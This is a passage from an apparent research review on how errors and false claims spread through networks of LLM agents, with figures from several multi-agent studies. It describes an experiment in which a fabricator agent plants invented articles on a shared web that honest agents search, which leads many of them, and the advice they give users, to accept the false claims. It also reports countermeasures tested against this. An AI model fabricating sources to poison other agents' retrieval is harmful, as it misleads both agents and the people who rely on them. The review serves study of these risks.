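Yu and colleagues then ran a test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in which they silenced the fabricator from round 5 onwards and left its articles on the web. By round 10, acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 points at any level of plausibility. A fabricator that stayed active added no more than 2.6 points.

This stability is unsurprising because the supporting articles were still there, the agents' notes recorded their earlier conclusions, and agents that accepted the claim kept publishing. Nothing new gave the agents a reason to reconsider. The experiment doesn't show which factor mattered most, and it covers too few rounds to show how long the false beliefs would last.

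The errors could also reach people who ask the agents for advice. After the interaction, Yu and colleagues asked honest agents to recommend three items from the category the invented item supposedly belonged to. Depending on the model, 15.3% to 75.8% of the answers included the invented item. When the agents searched again before answering, the range was 13.1% to 72.6%.

The researchers tested four countermeasures with Qwen3-8B. The first two in the table applied from the start, and the other two began after round 5. The fabricator stopped at round 5 in every case.

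| Countermeasure | Honest agents that accept | Claims that all honest agents accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Remind agents to judge independently and assess sources | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Label the genuine pages as official | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Add an article refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Send every agent a notice that the claim is false | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The official labels probably did little because the labelled pages don't mention the invented thing. An agent may trust those pages completely and still find no reason to reject the claim. The refuting article addresses the claim directly, but an agent may not see it, because the search results have only three places and many articles support the claim. Every agent receives the notice, whatever it searches for.

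Both corrections require someone to know that the claim is false. The notice, which was the most effective correction, also depends on agents trusting the platform. Yu and colleagues did not test whether agents would believe a mistaken notice just as readily. If so, notices could also spread errors effectively.

### Correct information in the right place

How far a claim spreads can also depend on which agents hold it. In Passaro and colleagues' naming game, a committed minority could be much smaller if its members had the most contacts. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) examined how position in the network affects accuracy. They asked networks of 100 agents, most of them running on Llama 3.1 8B, questions about novels, news events and facts that had recently changed.

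In each network, 35% of the agents received a passage that contained the answer. The others received randomly assigned passages, which could be wrong, incomplete or empty. Over ten rounds, each agent read the answers of the agents linked to it and chose the correct answer, a wrong one or "don't know".

Jain and colleagues varied which agents received the correct passages for the questions about novels. More agents ended up with the right answer when these passages went to influential agents, those at the start of a chain, near the root of a tree or with the most links. Giving the passages to less influential agents made little difference. Networks also did better when the best-connected agents ran on the stronger of two models.

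The paper's mean-field model helps explain the advantage of position. It calculates the probability θ that a randomly chosen link carries a message from an agent with the right answer, rather than following each agent separately. Suppose 10 agents have 20 outgoing links each and 90 agents have one each, for a total of 290 links. If only the 10 well-connected agents are right, θ is 200/290, or 0.69. If 10 of the others are right instead, θ is 10/290, or 0.03. In both cases 10% of agents are right, but agents receive far more correct messages in the first.

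The simplest version of the model has only right and wrong agents. A wrong agent becomes right with probability A and a right agent becomes wrong with probability B, and both depend on θ. The population settles when equal numbers switch in each direction, which happens when the share of right agents is

A / (A + B)

In an invented example, all agents have the same number of links, A = 0.1 + 0.4θ and B = 0.3 − 0.2θ. If 20% of agents are right, A is 0.18 and B is 0.26. In one step, 0.8 × 0.18 = 14.4% of the population becomes right and 0.2 × 0.26 = 5.2% becomes wrong, so the share of right agents rises to 29.2%. If 90% are right at the start, the share falls to 83.8% in one step. Both populations approach 71%, where equal numbers of agents become right and wrong in each step.

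Jain and colleagues prove that there is only one such balance if agents respond weakly enough to their contacts, relative to how often they switch. The population then reaches that balance from any starting point. If agents follow their contacts more strongly, there can be two stable outcomes, one where most agents are right and one where most are wrong. The starting point then determines which one the population reaches.

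A single balance seems to conflict with the placement experiment, because it implies that which agents know the answer first doesn't matter. But in the experiment, the passages stay in the agents' prompts, so a well-connected agent with a correct passage can send the right answer in every round. The simplified model leaves this out by giving all agents with the same number of incoming links the same chances of switching.

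Jain and colleagues also tested whether their full model could predict a real run. They fitted it to the first 150 interactions among 100 agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The predicted share of correct agents followed the actual share closely, with an average correlation of about 0.9.

Longer messages also reduced errors. On the news questions, 41% of agents ended up wrong when they could send only their answer, compared with 23% when they could write up to 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). The answer-only results varied widely (standard deviation 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1), which suggests that many runs ended with nearly all agents right or nearly all wrong. Agents that see only each other's answers may therefore agree on a false claim as firmly as on a true one.

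These networks were chains, trees and networks with a few highly connected agents. None was designed to have segregated clusters, and the paper leaves communities of agents to future work. Its results show how position affects the spread of correct and incorrect answers in connected networks.

### When agents build the network themselves

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), the agents help decide which agents become central in the network. The network starts with four agents and develops over 100 steps. At each step, the program proposes possible connections. One agent writes a message to persuade another to connect, and the recipient decides how much communication to allow.

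The stronger of two models usually became more influential, but the agents' roles could matter more. Agents told to explain answers gained more influence than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. The program adds to these inequalities because it more often proposes connections with the type of agent that already communicates most.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange messages for five rounds on each of 50 questions. They report that errors from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while errors from agents at the margin often stayed contained. Correct information also spread further when it came from central agents. A central position therefore extends the reach of whatever an agent sends, and whether this helps depends on how reliable the agent is.

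The size of this effect is uncertain because the results appear only in a chart, and the text and caption give different descriptions of its two panels. According to the text, the panels compare the spread of errors with the spread of correct information, but according to the caption, they compare networks in which reliable agents are central with networks in which they are not. The direction of the result is plausible under either description and agrees with the findings of Jain and colleagues.

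Limiting the influence of central agents can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how reliable those agents are. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy reduced communication from explainers to verifiers, accuracy improved modestly in networks where the explainers were less reliable. A similar reduction lowered accuracy where the dominant agents were the reliable ones. Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured how unequal the agents' influence was, but not whether the networks were segregated, so their results do not show whether a boundary between clusters would stop a central agent's error from spreading or merely keep corrections out.

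## Experiments that measure division and accuracy together

When a population is divided over a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, some agents must be wrong. If 60 agents answer yes and 40 answer no, either 40 or 60 of them are wrong. If all the agents agree, they may all be right or all be wrong. Errors in a divided population are therefore little evidence that clustering makes agents less accurate. An experiment can attribute errors to clustering only if agents with the same knowledge and instructions become less accurate when they hear mostly from their own side.

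### Claims that science has settled

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang and colleagues replaced the numerical agents of older opinion models with language models. According to a summary in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), the agents tended towards accurate consensus and split only when the prompt gave them a confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

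On questions with a known answer, agents that stay divided are less accurate as a group than agents that agree on the truth, so this result links division to error. But the prompt could cause both, even without a segregated network. Suppose five of ten agents start with the right answer and five with the wrong one, and a prompt tells all ten to dismiss whatever contradicts them. If they obey, the five wrong agents stay wrong whether they talk only to each other or to everyone. An experiment could separate the effects of the prompt and the network with one run that uses the prompt in a mixed network and another that omits it in a segregated network.

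The same kind of prompt also deepens division over politics, where no answer is correct. Piao and colleagues gave an explicit confirmation bias to varying shares of 100 agents, and opinions became more extreme as the share increased. Telling agents to prefer like-minded contacts had a similar effect.

Piao and colleagues also used their political set-up to test a factual question, whether the Earth is flat. After ten rounds, every agent strongly opposed the claim that it is. Three in ten would have started on the flat-Earth side if the initial mix of opinions was the same as in the political runs. The set-up that produced two camps on gun control can also produce agreement on the truth.

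The shape of the Earth is a very easy factual question, though. The model's training data contains a great deal about it, so the model could probably answer correctly before any message arrives. Piao and colleagues report no comparison with isolated agents, so the discussion may have contributed little. They also report only opinions for this test, so it is unclear whether the agents ever sorted into clusters. By contrast, Yu and colleagues used invented products, so training could not supply the answer, and agents running on several models usually accepted the false claims.

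*Hidden Anchors* provides some evidence that agents can move towards an answer that none of them started with. If three agents give the correct answer weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, any average lies between 0.3 and 0.5. In some model families, however, the weight on the correct answer left the starting range during deliberation. The paper attributes this to a hidden "anchor", an opinion that keeps pulling on the agent and differs from the one it first states. An accurate anchor could lead a whole population to the truth even if no agent had a convincing argument, while an inaccurate one could lead it away from the truth.

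### Partisan agents that become more accurate

Agents with partisan personas can still correct their beliefs. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, prompted agents to play Democrats or Republicans and found biases similar to those of human partisans. Discussion made the agents' beliefs more accurate, as it had for the people in Becker and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning the models (training them further) on human data seemed to strengthen this convergence towards accurate beliefs.

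As in Becker's experiments, this leaves open whether agents that also heard from the other party would have improved more.

### Personality, contact and group accuracy

Bin Tareaf measured polarisation and accuracy in the same runs to find out whether less polarised populations are also worse at factual tasks, as they might be if agreement reduces the variety of their estimates. He ran 991 simulations, more than half of them on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

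The experiment varies the agents' personalities. Each agent has a level between 0 and 1 for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the program draws each level from a bell curve for that trait. In the baseline condition, every curve is centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Other conditions raise one trait's centre to 0.8, lower it to 0.2, or change how much the agents differ. The prompt describes each level in words, using a nine-step scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high".

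Agents answered a 120-item personality questionnaire, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with the intended levels. Bin Tareaf warns that this proves little about behaviour, since an agent told that it is extraverted can answer correctly from its prompt.

The network starts with a few highly connected agents and changes as agents follow and unfollow each other. Besides the share of replies between opposite sides, Bin Tareaf measured closure, which is the E-I index with its sign reversed, so a higher value means more ties stay within a side. He measured group performance with the six World Bank quantities and the hidden-profile task.

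The table shows differences from the baseline on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over eight runs per condition. Asterisks mark differences that remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Without this correction, about one in twenty comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the conditions had no effect. Group accuracy is a standardised score, and higher is better.

| Condition | Variance of opinions | Replies across sides | Closure | Group accuracy |
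|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (actual values) | 1.263 | 0.165 | 0.361 | 0.106 |
| High agreeableness | −0.465* | −0.113* | +0.146 | −0.508 |
| High neuroticism | +0.271 | +0.014 | +0.105 | −0.317 |
| Very similar personalities | −0.772* | −0.123* | +0.313* | −0.735 |
| Very varied personalities | +0.318* | +0.018 | −0.056 | −0.048 |
| Personalities based on human survey data | −0.781* | −0.137* | +0.466* | −0.921* |

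Agents with similar personalities mostly ended up on one side and sent few replies to the other. Bin Tareaf calls such a population a "consensual" echo chamber. Highly agreeable agents also converged, and their opinions became more extreme. They sent 25 of their 598 replies to an opponent, compared with 72 of 435 in the baseline.

He argues that agreeable agents had plenty of opponents to reply to, because 4,069 pairs still disagreed, compared with 4,892 in the baseline. But the run he illustrates ended 98 to 2 on gun control, which leaves at most 392 disagreeing pairs, even counting each pair in both directions. Most of the other pairs probably disagreed about immigration, where opinions stayed more dispersed. On gun control, agreeable agents may have replied to few opponents simply because there were few.

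None of the conditions that raised or lowered a single trait changed group accuracy significantly after correction. In the table, only the population based on survey data did worse. The size of this loss is uncertain, because Bin Tareaf gives it as 0.921 in the table and 0.275 in the text. He may have standardised the scores differently in the two places. The survey respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample. The population's opinions varied much less than the baseline's, and it was not divided into two balanced camps.

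The high-neuroticism condition came closest to producing two lasting camps, and the illustrated run ended 51 to 49. Accuracy in that condition was 0.317 below the baseline, which was not statistically significant. But accuracy in the baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.689. If the other condition varied as much, and matching the runs did not reduce the noise, the standard error of the difference would be 0.689 × √(2/8), or about 0.34. An effect would then have to be about 0.8 to reach significance even before correction, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate loss of accuracy.

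### What the correlation with accuracy means

Bin Tareaf also compared all 258 main-model runs in this analysis. Runs with more replies across sides had more accurate group estimates, with a correlation of 0.41. Accuracy was slightly higher where opinions varied more, and slightly lower where opinions were more extreme or closure was higher.

These correlations could arise without any useful conversation. If individual errors stay the same, more varied estimates reduce a group's squared error, and a mix of personalities that produces varied estimates may also lead to more contact across sides. To rule this out, Bin Tareaf recalculated the correlations while holding constant the agents' individual accuracy, the variance of their estimates and the variety of their personalities.

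| Measure | Correlation with group accuracy | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Replies across sides | +0.41 | +0.24 |
| Variance of opinions | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Closure | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| Extremity | −0.20 | −0.12 |

Only the correlation for replies remained statistically significant. Bin Tareaf treats it as a real association, though not as proof that contact improves accuracy.

The remaining 0.24 is not good evidence of an additional benefit from contact, because it may reflect the way he combined six questions into one accuracy score. For a single question, individual error and the variance of estimates determine the group's error exactly, so holding both constant should leave nothing for contact to explain. That relation no longer holds exactly when six questions are standardised and combined, so a remainder can appear.

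The agents' estimates hardly changed after discussion, and the size of the change did not differ between conditions (p = 0.995). Posts announcing the questions received an average of 35 direct replies per run, but only 38 of the 100 agents took part in the discussion. Bin Tareaf concludes that personality probably affects accuracy through the estimates agents bring to the discussion. Among runs with the same mix of personalities, the correlation between contact and accuracy averaged only 0.107 and was not significant.

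Becker's participants saw their contacts' average directly, whereas Bin Tareaf's agents had to notice estimates in a feed that also contained posts about politics. This could explain why the participants revised their estimates while the agents hardly did.

The hidden-profile task was too hard to show much about how clustering affects accuracy. Only about 12% of agents running on Llama-3.1-8B chose the better candidate, and almost none running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B did, so clustering could not lower accuracy much further. The share of correct choices had almost no correlation with any measure of polarisation.

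Another limitation is that the agents divided over gun control and immigration, while the estimation task used World Bank figures. Agents on opposite sides of the gun debate have no obvious reason to make different errors about these figures, so the political divide didn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. Estimates of gun deaths or the number of immigrants would have been a more direct test.

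### Which effects appear on other models

Most comparisons on other models used five runs per condition, so even a consistent result can fail to reach significance. The Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gives a p-value of 0.0625 when all five differences point the same way. Bin Tareaf therefore relied mainly on t-tests.

High agreeableness reduced the share of replies across sides by 0.106 on Qwen2.5-14B, almost exactly as much as on Llama. But overall, single-trait effects had the same direction in these models only about as often as chance would predict. A joint effect of openness and agreeableness was more consistent. Raising openness increased the variance of opinions from 0.53 to 1.38 among disagreeable Llama agents, but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 among agreeable ones. This reversal appeared in three of the four models that passed the personality checks.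 Bin Tareaf reports the link between contact and accuracy only for Llama-3.1-8B.

He also changed settings such as the starting network, the number of active agents and the size of the feed. Most of the polarisation effects he checked kept the same direction. The accuracy effects did so less reliably, and his text and table give different figures for how often.

Bin Tareaf proposes changing the feed while keeping personalities fixed, which could show whether contact itself affects accuracy. His existing feed's preference for posts by like-minded authors may be too weak for this, since 33 of 36 effects on polarisation kept their direction when he removed it. An experiment might have to block all messages between sides and compare this with a feed in which half of the messages come from opponents.

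### News that agents rewrite again and again

In a segregated cluster, a story may pass through several like-minded agents before an outsider sees it. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme form of this with chains of 30 agents. Only the first agent saw the original article, and each of the others rewrote the version it received from the one before.

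All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The study used 21 personas, including a medical expert, a young parent and a sensationalist news agency. Its news "domains" are ten articles of about 100 to 200 words each, on seven subjects such as crime, education and sport. In one experiment, all 30 agents in a chain had the same persona. In the other, the program assigned personas at random and used each at most twice per chain. Each experiment produced 210 chains.

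Maurya and colleagues measured distortion by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, answer ten yes-or-no questions about every version. The misinformation index is the number of answers that are missing or differ from the reference answers, so it runs from 0 to 10. They then averaged the index over the chain, calling an average of up to 1 "factual error", one above 1 and up to 3 a "lie", and anything higher "propaganda".

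| Average index | Chains with one persona | Chains with mixed personas |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 47 | 13 |
| Above 1 and up to 3 | 97 | 18 |
| Above 3 | 66 | 179 |

Small losses add up because each agent treats the previous version as its source. If each rewrite loses 5% of the remaining details, only 0.95³⁰, or 21%, are left after 30 rewrites. The average index over such a chain would be about 5, well into the "propaganda" range.

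Like-minded agents can also distort a story in one direction. If one sensationalist agent turns a "rise" into a "surge", the next may turn the surge into a "crisis". The chain never returns to a neutral version, so each exaggeration becomes the starting point for another. In the most distorted chains with one persona, the index often jumped between the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high.

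Some of this follows instructions in the prompts. The young parent, whose chains had the highest average index (5.48), was told to remove or downplay anything inappropriate or harmful for children. The conservative religious leader was told to downplay content that contradicted its beliefs. Chains of medical experts, investigative journalists or neutral news agencies, whose prompts stress accuracy, averaged below 2.

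Mixed chains did worse, which at first seems to contradict the idea that like-minded agents compound error. This could happen if, for example, an article contained ten facts and each of five personas removed a different two. A chain with only one of these personas would lose two facts and then have nothing more to remove, while a chain with all five would lose all ten. A careful journalist later in the chain couldn't restore the missing facts.

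The random selection makes such losses likely. Eight of the 21 personas had an average index above 3 in their own chains. No persona appears more than twice, so a mixed chain of 30 has at least 15 personas, including at least two of those eight. A chain of medical experts has none of them.

This result doesn't show that mixing makes a social network less accurate, because a chain excludes the main ways in which contact outside a cluster might correct an error. An agent in a real network could hear several versions of a story and compare them, or look up the original.

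### How far to trust the misinformation index

The index mixes accuracy with completeness, so a text can have a higher index without containing false statements. For example, one of the articles reports that the tennis player Jack Draper reached his first Grand Slam quarter-final. A rewrite that leaves this out loses points, even if every remaining sentence is true. The label "propaganda" is also misleading, because the index doesn't measure whether an agent intended to persuade or deceive anyone.

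Several questions have no factual answer in the article. For instance, GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether a tennis tournament might lead to rumours about changes in the ranking system. The formula also treats "yes" as correct for all ten questions, but one asks whether the report attributed the fall in crime solely to law enforcement, which the original article doesn't claim. If the program applied the formula literally, a perfect copy of the article could lose a point. Elsewhere, Maurya and colleagues describe the reference as the answers given for the original version, which would avoid this problem.

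The index also fell to 1 or 0 from as high as 5 in some mixed chains. An agent that sees only a damaged version can't recover lost details except by guessing or drawing on its training, so some of these drops are probably due to inconsistencies in how GPT-4o-mini answered. Maurya and colleagues assume a perfect auditor, and their 210 results per experiment include no repeated runs that would show how much the results vary by chance.

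The gap between 66 and 179 heavily distorted chains is large, and both kinds of chain received the same questions, so mixed chains probably preserved less of the original information. It is unclear how many more false statements they contained.

### Experiments that change who hears whom

To test the effect of clustering directly, researchers must control the amount of contact between agents and be able to score their answers. Cau and colleagues varied homophily, but their question about the Ship of Theseus has no correct answer. Jain and colleagues scored factual answers and varied the shape of the network, but they did not vary whether similar agents were connected. On questions where training had given the models strong expectations, adding agents reduced the share that answered correctly. Rewording the questions made little difference to most results.

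Zhang and Krishnamurthy's frozen networks isolate the effect of the source's position but not the effect of homophily, because the agents had not sorted themselves by their beliefs about the questions.

Yu and colleagues came closest to measuring division and accuracy together with their two communities, although the shared web weakened the separation. Claude Opus 5 accepted false claims less often in that layout, which suggests that separation can sometimes keep errors out.

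| Study | Was clustering varied? | Was there a ground truth? | What received a score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* | No, the prompt varied confirmation bias | Yes | Agents' opinions | Accurate consensus, but division with confirmation bias |
| Chuang and colleagues, partisan personas | No, the comparison is before and after discussion | Yes | Agents' beliefs | More accurate after discussion |
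| Piao and colleagues, flat Earth | No, agents chose their contacts | Yes | Each agent's opinion | Every agent rejected the false claim |
| Bin Tareaf | Only observed, while personalities varied | Yes | Individual and group estimates, and choice of candidate | More contact went with better group estimates, but the cause is unclear |
| Maurya and colleagues | No network, only chains with one or several personas | Partly, since some questions were speculative | Each rewritten text | Mixed chains lost more information |
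| Yu and colleagues | Yes for messages, no for search | Yes | Each honest agent's verdict | Little difference for most models |
| Cau and colleagues | Yes | No | No factual answers | High homophily could preserve division |
| Jain and colleagues | No, network shape and placement of information varied | Yes | Each agent's answer | More correct answers when influential agents had the right information |
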